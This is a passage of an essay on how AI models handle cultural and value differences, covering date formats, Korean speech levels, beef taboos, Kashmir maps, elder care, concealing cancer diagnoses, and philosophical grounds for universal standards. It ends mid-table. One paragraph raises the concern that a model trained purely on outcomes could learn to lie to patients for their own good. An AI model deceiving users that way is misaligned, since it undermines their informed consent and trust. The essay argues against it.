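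Asking takes up the user's time, so the model should ask only when a wrong guess would do damage or the user would be unlikely to notice it. Often the model can avoid guessing. For example, a medicine schedule should spell out the month, because "3 April" means the same to everybody. When the model does guess, it can briefly mention the assumption and let the user correct it.

Kazeev and Phan list language register and dietary defaults, along with date formats, among "genuinely arbitrary local conventions". That is right for many users, but register and diet can also involve duties. Disputed borders can also look like a matter of convention when they are far from it.

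### Forms of address

Korean verb endings show the speaker's rank relative to the listener, so a model answering in Korean has to choose a level of formality. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, give the example of a reply that opens with a casual Korean version of "Good question!". The phrase is grammatical, but it carries over an English habit and sounds awkward. They also note that Korean emails to superiors often begin with a remark about the season or the weather, which English-language tests of email writing rarely take into account.

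Convention determines which words count as polite, and the model should follow it. A polite form is the safer default, since people forgive too much courtesy more easily than too little, and the user can ask for something more casual. In a letter, the recipient's conventions usually matter more than the writer's. If someone in Chicago wants help with an email to a director in Seoul, the model should suggest opening with a remark about the weather and explain why.

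Whether people should rank one another by age, sex or job is a separate question, and Koreans themselves disagree about it. If a user asks for a dialogue between a husband and wife without describing them, a model that has the wife use a more deferential speech level than her husband takes a position on marriage. Having both use the same level avoids this, and the user can still ask for something else. If a junior employee asks for an email that addresses her manager as an equal, the model should write it and warn her that the manager may find it disrespectful.

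### Dinner, and beef

Whether people eat dinner at six or at ten is a neutral matter, but what they eat often isn't, and a user's country or religion is a weaker guide to it than one might expect. In The Nation's *What's Behind India's 'Beef Lynchings'?*, a writer recalls his Hindu family in India in the 1960s and 1970s. His mother and grandparents were vegetarians, while the others enjoyed chicken, fish or mutton on special occasions. He had never eaten beef there. Knowing only that the household was Indian and Hindu would not have been enough for a model to choose a meal for it.

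Eating beef does not count as a neutral difference, because many Hindus regard avoiding it as a duty. The article describes bans on cow slaughter as a pretext for violence against India's Muslims. But a duty may not apply to everyone. Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl (2018), in *Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms*, studied 100 Hindu and Muslim children in India, aged 9 to 15. Quartz's *Kids in India might be the future of religious tolerance* describes one of the stories used in the study, in which a Muslim named Masood eats beef. According to Dahl's account in UC Santa Cruz (2018), most of the Hindu children thought that Muslims could eat beef and should follow Muslim norms.

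Such a rule falls between Turiel's two classes. In a study by Nucci and Turiel, Orthodox Jewish children in the United States similarly said that no authority could cancel certain religious rules, but that the rules did not apply to everybody. Levine and Rottman (2019) found that Mormon and Muslim participants moralised their religious norms, while Jewish participants did not.

Rules that bind only a group's members are fairly easy for a model to respect, because it can apply each person's rule to that person's food. A user who asks for a beef stew recipe should get one, whether in Jaipur or Chicago, without a comment about eating beef. If the user is cooking for Hindu neighbours, the model should point out the problem and offer a version without beef. If a user just asks for "a stew", the model can pick one, since anyone who avoids beef will see it in the ingredients and can ask for something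 else.

A model should take more care with hidden ingredients, because a guest cannot see beef stock in a soup or gelatine in a dessert. If it knows a guest avoids beef, it should mention these ingredients without waiting for a question. If the user hasn't described the dinner guests' diets, the model can usefully ask what they don't eat.

### Borders on a map

A border seems to be a clear example of a convention. Somebody chose where to draw it and could have chosen differently, and it marks where each government's responsibilities end. Neighbouring countries agree on most of the world's borders, and a model can draw those as agreed.

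Where to draw the border in Kashmir is not a neutral difference, judged by how both sides see it. India and Pakistan each administer part of the region and claim more than they administer. Each holds that the other's map is wrong, and neither regards the line as one arbitrary solution among several. Even so, two users who ask for a map of South Asia may each think the request is routine.

Location, the usual last resort for missing context, is harmful here. A model that drew the Indian version for users in Delhi and the Pakistani version for users in Lahore would be telling each of them that there was no dispute. Who administers a valley and who claims it are matters of fact, so the default map should be the same everywhere. It should show the Line of Control, which separates the parts that India and Pakistan administer, mark it as disputed and name the claimants. If a user needs one government's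 official map, for a school exam perhaps, the model can draw it and label it as that government's version. (Some countries also regulate by law how maps may show their borders.)

The label can be short, because someone planning a trek in Ladakh needs to see where the disputed line runs but does not need the history of the dispute.

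## Intermediate differences: shared values ranked differently

When an old man keeps falling, his daughter may weigh his safety, his wish to run his own life, her duty to him and her own job in deciding whether he should live with her. People who care about all four still disagree about which should give way, so a model cannot look up the answer as it can look up how a country writes its dates.

Kazeev and Phan set two conditions for an intermediate difference: no external benchmark settles it, and both sides respect the floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. Their examples are individualism against collectivism, economic growth against conservation, and direct against indirect communication. A disagreement over whether a drug prevents strokes fails the first condition, because trials can settle it. If the daughter wants to bribe an official to get her father a place in a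 better home, she is ranking loyalty to her family above impartial rules, as many people do. That difference fails the second condition, because a model that helped her would be helping to break the law.

Competence is the hardest of the four properties to apply. Kazeev and Phan want developers to judge advice by its results instead of by whether the user liked it, but which results matter depends on the user's goal. A plan that prevents further falls succeeds if the aim was safety but fails if the aim was to let the father live out his life in his own house. A model therefore can't advise competently until it knows the goal or has made a good guess at it. This is why Kazeev and Phan call advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age "incompetent, not principled".

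The criterion applies to general rankings, but a particular case may still have a clear answer. If the father needs two people to lift him at night and his daughter lives alone, she cannot look after him by herself, no matter how highly she ranks family duty.

### Why two rankings can both be reasonable

The best-known philosophical account of such conflicts is the value pluralism of Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford. In essays such as *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he argued that people pursue many things that are good in themselves, among them liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty. Some of these cannot be fully achieved together, even with unlimited money and goodwill, and they cannot be measured on a common scale. Someone can therefore choose well and still lose something of value, as when a daughter must choose between keeping her job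 and caring for her father.

Berlin denied that this was relativism. If values were like a taste for coffee over champagne, he wrote, there would be nothing more to say about them. He thought people could understand and argue about a way of life they would never choose, because they recognise the values it serves.

Some rankings of values are better than others, even without a common scale. A man who leaves his father lying on the floor to avoid missing a football match has ranked his values badly, even though pleasure is a real good. Berlin himself expected people to weigh values against each other in concrete situations. Value pluralism thus supports leaving the ranking to the user in many cases, but not all.

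Some philosophers reject Berlin's theory altogether. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that values such as liberty and equality support each other once we understand them properly. If he is right, there may be a correct answer to the daughter's question. But nobody has a benchmark for identifying it that both sides would accept. A developer would therefore be in much the same position, so the criterion doesn't depend on Berlin's theory being true.

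### Which values people share

Much of the evidence on whether people in different cultures recognise the same values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) sets out his theory, in which people and cultures differ in how important they consider each value relative to the others. This relative importance guides action, because most acts serve some values and work against others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but work against pleasure, excitement and independence.

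*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared the importance of Schwartz's ten basic values in samples from 63 nations, including about 14,000 schoolteachers and 19,000 students. For 13 nations, the study also had samples that were representative, or nearly so, of a country or region. Participants rated specific items, such as "honoring parents and elders", from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi adjusted the ratings so that each sample averaged about 4.

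| Value | Central goal | Average in 13 nations | Singapore teachers, compared with all teachers | US students, compared with all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to you | 4.72 | −0.01 | +0.11 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 | −0.48 | −0.21 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 | −0.16 | −0.48 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 | +0.46 | −0.13 |
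| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms | 4.19 | +0.39 | +0.20 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 | −0.25 | +0.52 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 | −0.50 | +0.70 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | 2.85 | +0.56 | +0.14 |
| Power | Status and control over others | 2.35 | +0.09 | +0.28 |

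The ranking of values was similar almost everywhere. On average, benevolence came first and power last among teachers, among students and across the 13 national samples. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each national sample's ratings with the average of the other 12. The median correlation was 0.92, and the lowest was 0.80, for Chile. The median was 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

The main exceptions were the Black African samples, which put conformity first and rated self-direction unusually low. The correlation was only 0.57 among Ugandan students. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that these priorities arose because the participants grew up in households averaging more than ten people, where living together required obedience and left little privacy. They present this explanation as plausible but untested, and some of the African data were unreliable.

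Groups whose value ratings correlate highly can still differ on particular values. Singapore's teachers rated self-direction one and a half standard deviations below the average for teachers, and tradition about one above it. The American students rated self-direction lower than students elsewhere did, and conformity and tradition higher, which does not fit the usual picture of their country. These figures are decades old, and averages do not show how much people vary within a country.

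Nearly everyone rates benevolence highly. Teachers in Singapore rated it at 4.67, and teachers in general at 4.68. A woman who takes her father in and a woman who finds him a good care home may both be acting out of concern for him. They are more likely to differ over honouring parents, which Schwartz counts under conformity, and choosing one's own goals, which he counts under self-direction. The survey cannot show which of them is right. It also cannot predict what either will do, because someone who usually puts independence first may make an exception for her father.

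### Whether to move a father into a care home

Suppose a woman writes to a model that her father is 82, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. She works full time, and her brother lives near their father. She asks whether she should move him into a care home. If the model assumes that independence comes first, it might answer:

> I'd start with what your father wants, because this is his decision for as long as he can make it. If he would rather stay where he is, you could look into an alarm, grab rails and a carer who visits every day. If that isn't enough, you could visit a few homes together and let him choose. You can be a good daughter without giving up your job or doing the nursing yourself.

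If it assumes that family duty comes first, the answer changes:

> Before you look at any homes, talk to your brother about having your father live with one of you. Ask your employer about carer's leave or shorter hours. He looked after you when you were small, and at his age the company of his family will mean a great deal. A home makes sense if he comes to need nursing that the two of you can't provide.

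Or the model could say what its advice depends on:

> Two falls in one winter need a doctor's attention whatever you decide, since his medicines, eyesight or blood pressure may be the cause. The next step depends on what matters most to you and your father. If it's most important that he lives as he likes, you could start with daily help in his own house. If you want to look after him within the family, it would help to agree with your brother who will do what, including the nights, before anyone changes their job. Has your father said what he wants? Would you like him to live with you?

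None of these answers is false or recommends anything illegal. The answers that put independence or duty first would each suit some users, but both leave their assumptions unstated, so a user who doesn't share them may not notice. When independence comes first, a woman who thinks of a care home as abandonment gets a list of homes to visit. Putting duty first gives a woman who can't bear the thought of living with her father a reason to feel guilty.

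The answer that states its assumptions is less decisive and may annoy someone who wanted a recommendation, but the model can make up for this in its next reply. If she writes back that her father would hate to live among strangers and that she would like him to live with her, the model should drop the alternatives and help her plan the move. Kazeev and Phan recommend Overton pluralism (setting out the range of reasonable views) for intermediate differences. That is a good way to begin, but she can choose only one arrangement for her father, and at some point she needs help carrying it out.

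"Independence first" also leaves open whose independence counts. For the father, it might mean staying in his own house, falls and all. For his daughter, it might mean not having to drive there every evening. Duty can pull in both directions as well, since many old people think it their duty not to be a burden on their children. The model will therefore learn more by asking what the father wants than by working out whether the family's culture is individualist or collectivist. (Whether current models lean towards one answer is a separate question, which researchers have tested in audits of their advice.)

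### Hiding a diagnosis from the patient

A request can also change class partway through. For example, a man writes that his mother has incurable cancer and that the family has decided she must not find out, and he wants help.

Many people would sympathise with the family. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. An interviewer from each participant's own ethnic group described a person whose cancer had spread and could not be cured.

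| Group | Doctor should tell the patient they have cancer | Doctor should tell the patient they will probably die | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |

At least 90 per cent of each group thought the doctor should tell the family. Most Korean Americans (57 per cent) wanted the family to decide about life support, as did 45 per cent of Mexican Americans. Ethnicity predicted these attitudes better than age, education or income did.

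Ethnicity is a poor guide to what any one patient wants. The Korean Americans whom Blackhall and colleagues interviewed split almost evenly over whether to tell a patient the diagnosis. Among Mexican Americans, 83 per cent of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers favoured telling the patient, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The interviewers also asked about patients in general, and people may want something different for themselves. Openness is also a fairly recent custom in the West. The paper cites surveys in which 90 per cent of American doctors in 1961 did not tell patients they had cancer, while by 1979, 97 per cent had a policy of telling them.

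For *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (2026), Hu, Zhao and colleagues interviewed 41 relatives of cancer patients at five hospitals in Jiangsu, China. Some families told the patient that a tumour was just a lump, or described chemotherapy as medicine to help the body recover. According to the relatives, doctors urged them to tell the patient but generally respected their choice. Patients often became suspicious, and some searched for their symptoms online.

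Hu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which about 90 per cent of Chinese cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, but half of the relatives concealed it. Results varied widely between studies, so the figure for relatives could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 67 per cent. A model that deferred to Chinese culture as these relatives describe it would act against the wishes of most patients. Hu and colleagues add that Confucianism values trustworthiness and righteousness as well as family harmony, so the tradition also contains reasons against concealment.

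Families also act on a factual belief that the news would crush the patient. Hu and colleagues cite a review of 23 studies in which disclosure did not harm patients' overall quality of life, and fully informed patients had more vitality. This is somewhat reassuring, but disclosure may not explain the difference in vitality. Several of the Jiangsu families waited to tell the patient until treatment had gone well, so informed patients may have been healthier to begin with.

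The model can help the son with much of what he wants, which may include deciding who should talk to his mother and when, how much to tell her at once and which words to use. These choices involve only intermediate differences, provided that somebody finds out what she wants. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, a paper on an aggressive brain cancer, advises doctors to express respect for the family's values, explain that the medical team will not lie, and ask the patient whether she wants to hear the information herself or leave it to her relatives. Blackhall and colleagues recommend a similar question. In their view, a patient who hands the matter to her family is exercising her autonomy. If the mother says "talk to my son", the family can follow its own ranking without deceiving her.

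One objection is that the question would give the secret away. A doctor can avoid this by asking before the test results arrive. Some families would still consider the question a burden on a sick woman. Participants in a Bangladeshi study, *Disclosure of true medical information*, thought much the same of direct disclosure. But the burden is small, and unless someone asks, the family cannot tell whether she is one of the many patients who want to know.

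If she does want to know and the family refuses, hiding the diagnosis will eventually require a lie. The model should not write a false test report, tell her that chemotherapy is a vitamin drip or promise her a recovery. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit on how a model may pursue good results, so they rule out a kind lie however much good it might do. They worry that a developer who trained a model purely on outcomes would teach it to lie to people for their own good, because overstating a treatment's chances can persuade patients to keep taking it. Lying about the drip would also undermine her consent, because she cannot properly agree to chemotherapy if she thinks it is something else. The model can still do what an honest doctor can, and choose what to emphasise and the order in which she learns things.

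The model's decision is harder if the son asks it to write what he will say. The words would be his, but if they describe the tumour as harmless, the model has written a falsehood for his mother to believe. Kazeev and Phan's view that a model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a testimonial suggests a limit. The model could write, "The doctors found a growth, and you start treatment on Monday. I'll be there. If you want to know more, ask me or the doctor, and we'll tell you." That leaves out the word "cancer", but she can learn the truth by asking, as long as the son keeps his promise. Without the promise, the message would help conceal the diagnosis.

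If the mother types the name of her medicine into the model herself, it should tell her that doctors use it to treat cancer. It can first ask how much she wants to know, and answer gently, but it should not lie to her, because her family cannot consent to that on her behalf.

### Whose ranking counts inside a family

One participant in the Jiangsu study explained why nobody had told a grandmother her diagnosis. The eldest uncle, who had the final say, opposed telling her. His youngest brother, who paid most of the bills, agreed with him, and everyone else followed. When a user says that "our family" prefers something, the preference may belong to one or two people, and someone else may have to live with the result.

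The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made this into a general objection in her essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). She argued that cultures are much concerned with home and family life, where most of them give men control over women. Defenders of special rights for cultural groups tend to look at public life and treat each group as a unit. Deferring to a group therefore strengthens whoever already has power in it, usually older men. Her example was France, which in the 1980s quietly allowed immigrants to bring in more than one wife. When reporters eventually interviewed the wives, the women said polygamy was barely tolerable in their home countries and unbearable in France. Okin wanted women to take part in any negotiation over a group's rights, especially young women, because older women often help enforce the rules.

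The care-home answer that put duty first has the fault she described. It includes advice for the daughter to ask her employer about shorter hours, but no similar advice for her brother, who lives nearer. If the daughter follows the advice, she may lose pay, a pension and the chance to return to work.

The criterion for intermediate differences does not exclude unequal treatment. Kazeev and Phan give gender roles as an example of values that no external benchmark can settle. A family that expects its daughter, but not its son, to stop working may break no law and tell no lies, so its expectation looks like an intermediate difference. Yet they also class reproducing a population's misogyny as a violation of the floor, without explaining which of their four properties it violates. A developer therefore also needs either a requirement of equal treatment in the floor or a rule about who may set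 the ranking.

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished two kinds of claims a group can make, to help decide which deserve support. External protections shield the group from the decisions of the larger society, as when an indigenous people stops outsiders from buying up its land. Internal restrictions limit what the group's own members may do, as when a community punishes those who leave its religion. Kymlicka thought liberals should support many external protections and generally oppose internal restrictions.

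Okin replied that this would miss most of what holds women back, because it happens at home and without any formal rule. In his response, Kymlicka agreed that liberals need an account of internal restrictions that covers family life. Other critics thought Okin had gone too far. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin wrote from the standpoint of the dominant Western culture and gave too little weight to what women in other traditions think about their own lives. A daughter may well want to look after her father and consider it the best use of her next five years.

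Kymlicka's distinction also applies to the advice a model gives, even though a model cannot grant group rights. If the daughter wants to care for her father, the model should not treat her choice as a mistake just because its developers would have kept the job. This protects her from outsiders. If she is reluctant and the model tells her that people in her culture look after their parents, it is enforcing a restriction on her on behalf of a company that may know very little about her community. The model should therefore take the ranking from what she says she wants and never infer it from her background.

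What she says may be the result of pressure. If she writes "I have to, there's nobody else", the model cannot check. It can point out once, without arguing, that her brother could share the work, that she may be entitled to leave from work or to temporary care for her father, and that giving up her job will affect her pension. If she still wants to go ahead, it should help her do it well and not keep raising doubts.

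Her brother may instead write to ask how to get her to give up her job and look after their father. The model can help him prepare for an honest conversation, and its answer should include what she would lose and what he could offer to do himself. It should not help him invent a doctor's opinion that leaves her no choice. The developer can test for the problem Okin described by changing "sister" to "brother" in such requests and checking whether the model still suggests that the writer should keep their job.

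## Grounds for a standard that holds in every culture

When a model refuses to help a man make up a doctor's opinion to get his sister to quit her job, it applies a rule that he never agreed to and that his relatives may reject. A developer who applies this rule in every country should be able to give the family a reason for it. Anthropologists, philosophers, business ethicists and AI researchers have proposed several reasons, which lead to quite different minimum standards. Some thoughtful people have argued that there should be no universal minimum.

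### The case against any floor

In 1947 the United Nations was preparing a declaration of human rights for the whole world, and UNESCO, its cultural body, asked for outside views. The American anthropologist Melville Herskovits answered with a statement that can be reduced to three claims:

1. People develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for their cultures.
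2. Nobody has found a scientific way to rank cultures as better or worse.
3. Values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's code cannot apply to humanity as a whole.

Herskovits was concerned for colonised peoples and minorities. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, he thought that "universal" rights would encode Euro-American ideas about the individual and private property, and would end up serving empires. He wrote his own statement in a personal capacity, but the association's journal published it, and people later treated it as something like the association's official position.

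The argument has the familiar problem of a duty of tolerance. Either the duty is itself a common standard, or it is only a value of Herskovits's own culture and cannot bind the empires he feared. The lack of a scientific ranking of cultures doesn't solve this problem, since it supports respect for other cultures no more than indifference to them.

Herskovits also made an exception for governments that oppressed their people or conquered their neighbours. He hoped that the people's own underlying values would turn them against such a government. Another anthropologist, Julian Steward, objected in 1948 that his colleagues had to choose between tolerating everything and fighting intolerance and conquest in all their forms.

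David Wong, a philosopher who defends relativism, tried in 1984 to repair the link between relativism and tolerance. He added a principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true and another society restricts its press for the good of the community, we may have no argument against the restriction that its members would have reason to accept, so under Wong's principle we should leave them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Wong took the principle from Kant, who rejected relativism, and that it gives a reason only to societies that already accept it. If the principle applied to everyone, it would be another standard common to all societies.

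The American Anthropological Association has since changed its position. In 1999 its members voted for a declaration that takes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its "base line" and accepts an "ethical responsibility to protest and oppose" when a society denies people the chance to realise their humanity. The association's 2020 statement describes rights as inherent in human existence, but describes earlier attempts to write them down as culture-bound. On that view, a minimum standard exists for all cultures, but nobody has yet described it properly.

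### What a relativist can still rule out

Wong's later work accepts limits from the start. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of his *Natural Moralities*, sets out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In many serious moral disagreements, both sides hold the same values but rank them differently, and each can see that the other is being reasonable.
2. The function of morality is to sustain social cooperation and help individuals flourish.
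3. Human needs and motives limit which moralities can do this, but many different ones can.
4. Nothing else singles out one of them, so there is more than one true morality, and within the limits a group's own norms settle what is true for its members.

Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, calls the result a "bounded plurality". A developer can use the bounds. Since people are partly self-interested, any adequate morality must include reciprocity, some fitting return of good for good. It must protect close relationships, such as family ties, because children need them to become capable adults. It must also include what Wong calls accommodation, a commitment to live peacefully with people who disagree, to learn from them and to compromise where possible.

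Other philosophers have reached similar positions from different assumptions. David Copp, also a relativist of a kind, argues that every society has the same basic needs and that any justified moral code must promote the survival, self-respect and friendships of a society's members. Philippa Foot, who believed that morality is objective, thought that some disputes have no single answer but that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was simply wrong. A developer can therefore defend a few universal limits without first deciding whether relativism is true.

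The reviewer objects that few people seem to become less confident when a reasonable person disagrees with them, though the argument assumes they do. The reviewer adds that a universalist could explain the variety by saying that one general principle requires different things in different circumstances. For a developer, the most serious difficulty is deciding which group counts. Confucian families in the United States belong to two groups that rank family duty differently, and a group's norms may result from coercion. Wong recognizes this difficulty, but the reviewer thinks he says too little about it.

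Wong's limits are also deliberately broad. For example, a lord who protects his servants in return for their obedience is practising a kind of reciprocity. A minimum standard based only on these limits might permit much that most developers would want to exclude.

The relativist Gilbert Harman argues that telling someone what they ought to do implies that they have a motive for doing it, and that such motives usually come from an implicit agreement with other people. If he is right, a developer may be unable to say truthfully that the brother ought not to deceive his sister. But the floor does not depend on that judgment, because it governs the developer's own product and the developer has certainly agreed to it.

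### Human rights as an agreement with several foundations

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor asked whether the world could agree on human rights without one side imposing them on another. He thought people with incompatible beliefs about God or human nature could accept the same norms of conduct, each for their own reasons. He based this on John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. Taylor also quoted the French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who said in 1949 that he was certain only his own justification of human rights was sound, but that he could still agree on the rights themselves with people who were just as certain of a different justification.

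The proposal separates three things that Western talk of rights usually combines. The first is a norm, such as the norm against killing. The second is a legal form, which makes protection from killing something like a person's property. "I have a right to life" means more than "it is wrong to kill me", because the holder of a right can help to enforce it and can in principle waive it. The third is a philosophy on which individuals come before society and authority depends on their consent. Taylor finds similar norms in many cultures. The legal form was unusually prominent in medieval Europe, and seventeenth-century philosophers turned it into a theory of human nature. Critics such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, who thought rights would dissolve communities, tended to attack all three together. Taylor suspected that both the legal form and the philosophy would need to change before everyone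 could accept the norms.

A developer can apply the distinction when drafting. "Do not help an employer keep a worker's passport to stop him leaving" is a norm of conduct that a Buddhist, a Catholic and a socialist could each accept without agreeing on why it is right. To accept "Promote individual autonomy", they would have to adopt a particular philosophy.

Cultures disagree on some of the subjects where a developer most needs agreement. *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), the Carnegie Council's report on the workshop, describes gender equality as a right that some cultures do not readily accommodate. Taylor advised campaigners not to present it as a radical break with the past, since that could provoke a fundamentalist backlash. This is sensible advice for persuading people, but a model has to answer requests before anyone has been persuaded. Another participant, Donald Emmerson,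 observed that authoritarian states make it hard for a consensus to form. A government's signature on a treaty is poor evidence of what its people accept if critics risk prison.

Asian states adopted the Bangkok Declaration in 1993 while preparing for a world conference on human rights. They accepted that human rights are universal, but insisted on the significance of "national and regional particularities" and of different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. They also stressed national sovereignty and opposed making aid conditional on human rights. Some leaders in the region went further and contrasted Western freedom with "Asian values" of discipline and loyalty.

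In a 1997 lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the economist Amartya Sen disputed the claim that Asian values give less importance to freedom than Western ones. He argued that Asia has about 60 per cent of the world's population, and no set of values separates all of it from everyone else. Its traditions include support for freedom and tolerance. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka had edicts carved calling for respect towards all religious sects. When a follower asked Confucius how to serve a prince, he advised telling the truth even if it gave offence. Sen added that the West has also had many authoritarian thinkers, and that the idea of freedom for everyone is fairly recent there too.

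Sen's examples undermine the claim that liberty is foreign to Asia, but they don't show that most people in any Asian country now accept a particular right. Ashoka's tolerance was also a ruler's policy, which his subjects could not claim against him as a right in Taylor's sense. The diplomatic record gives some further support for a universal standard. At the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in June 1993, 171 states, including those that had met in Bangkok, agreed that regional particularities matter but that every state has a duty to protect all human rights, whatever its political, economic or cultural system.

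Developers who appeal to human rights, as OpenAI does, can point to an existing written agreement. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights explicitly covers equality by forbidding distinctions of race, sex, religion or birth. But the agreement is between states, and many of their citizens reject parts of it.

### Hypernorms and the company abroad

Companies operating in many countries faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. Two American business ethicists, Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee, proposed a solution in the 1990s. They imagined people drawing up a contract for economic life without knowing which community they would belong to. They argued that these people would give each community "moral free space" in which to make its own rules, because business needs rules and no general theory can supply them all. A community's rule would bind its members only if most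 of them accepted and followed it, and if they were free to object or to leave. The rule would also have to be compatible with hypernorms, principles so fundamental that people can use them to judge all other norms.

Moral free space covers roughly the differences classed here as neutral and intermediate, and hypernorms correspond to the floor. The condition that people must be able to object and leave is a useful addition. A fifteen-year-old bride can do neither, so on this account the custom does not bind her even if everyone around her approves of it.

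To identify hypernorms, Donaldson and Dunfee looked for convergence. In *Ties That Bind* (1999), they listed eleven kinds of evidence, including agreement among major religions, the laws of many countries and global industry standards. A manager who found at least two kinds supporting a principle could presume it was a hypernorm until somebody showed otherwise.

Convergence has sometimes supported unjust norms. Two centuries ago, an observer could have cited religious teaching and the laws of many countries to show that wives must obey their husbands. Don Mayer and Anita Cava raised a related problem in 1995, asking whether the theory could treat sex discrimination as wrong everywhere when so many societies practised it. Donaldson and Dunfee can reply that convergence is evidence for a hypernorm but does not make it binding, so further argument may overturn the presumption. That reply is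 fair, but the further argument must rest on something other than convergence, and Donaldson and Dunfee deliberately leave open what ultimately justifies a hypernorm.

Donaldson's 1996 article *Values in Tension* gave managers more practical tests. He began with three core values: respect for human dignity, respect for basic rights, and good citizenship. He then separated conflicts that arise from different levels of economic development from those that arise from different traditions. If the conflict is about development, a manager should ask whether people at home would accept the practice if their country were at a similar stage. If it is about tradition, the practice is permissible only if it violates no core value and the company cannot do business successfully without it. Exchanging gifts in Japan might meet both conditions.

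The development test suits a model well. If a mother in a poor country asks for a timetable that lets her thirteen-year-old help at the family's market stall after school, the developer can ask whether people in its own country would have accepted this when they were equally poor. They probably would have. Sending the child to work in a mine would be different because it is dangerous at any level of income. The test for traditions is less suitable, because a model should not have to show that a harmless custom is commercially unavoidable before following it, and the core values already rule out harmful customs.

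### Morals that appear everywhere

A developer might hope to find the floor by looking for moral rules that every society already has. The best-known recent search is *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) by the anthropologists Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. They started from a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and it predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

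- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting what others already possess

The researchers searched an archive of ethnographic writing on 60 societies from every inhabited region, drawn from more than 600 sources. They recorded each passage that described one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and the behaviour was described as good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one.

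The study is strong evidence against the claim that moralities have nothing in common, but the archive did not contain evidence of all seven behaviours for every society, and ethnographers may have left out what they found unremarkable. The study also covered only behaviour that the theory being tested already counted as cooperative. Most importantly, it measured whether people approved of each behaviour in general, and two societies that approve of loyalty can still disagree about whether loyalty to a brother comes before loyalty to the law.

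The seven rules also make a poor minimum standard. A defender of caste could cite three of them: deference to superiors, loyalty to one's group and respect for existing possessions. None of the seven requires people to treat outsiders as well as members of their own group. Even complete agreement on the rules would not show that they were right, since slavery was once accepted across much of the world.

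A defender of this approach can make the weaker claim that, if almost everyone values returning favours and helping relatives, a model can explain a refusal in terms most users will recognise. The brother who wants to deceive his sister, for example, probably agrees that he owes her something for the years she has spent helping their father.

### External benchmarks

Kazeev and Phan try to avoid depending on agreement. Their floor consists of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, and they defend it with an argument about what kind of standard each of these is:

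1. Something other than people's preferences settles whether an answer meets each of the four. For accuracy it is reality, for competence it is results, for honesty it is the model's own estimate of what is true, and for lawfulness it is whether people apply rules predictably and impersonally.
2. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with accurate information, competent help, honest dealing and predictable rules.
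3. Values such as gender roles have no external benchmark, so a developer could only arrive at a view of them by adding up opinions.
4. Developers should therefore hold the four properties fixed everywhere, and let other values vary as long as they respect the four.

Kazeev and Phan describe this as "an objectivity of means, not of ends". They contrast it with a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. They argue that nobody can check the result of such an idealisation, whereas researchers can already measure whether a model's forecasts come true.

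The argument works best for accuracy. A village that rejects the germ theory of disease still wants its children to survive, and a model that gets the facts wrong will not help. The argument is less convincing for honesty. Kazeev and Phan concede that a better-informed humanity might approve of some lies told out of kindness, and they rule those lies out anyway. A benchmark shows that developers can measure honesty, but not that honesty should always take priority over kindness. Giving it that priority is a judgment about ends, although it may well be the right one.

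### Can the four properties exclude caste segregation?

Kazeev and Phan want a broad floor. They say the commitments that stop an AI from endorsing caste segregation, domestic violence or everyday corruption should not vary with local opinion. As with misogyny, though, they don't explain which of the four properties caste segregation violates. If it violates none, it may count as a legitimate trade-off under their own criterion.

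Suppose the owner of a block of flats in an Indian town asks a model to help him keep out Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order.

| Property | What it rules out | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Telling residents that Dalits spread disease | A rule that the owner defends as custom, without any factual claim |
| Competence | A plan that leaves his flats empty | A plan that fills the flats and keeps Dalits out |
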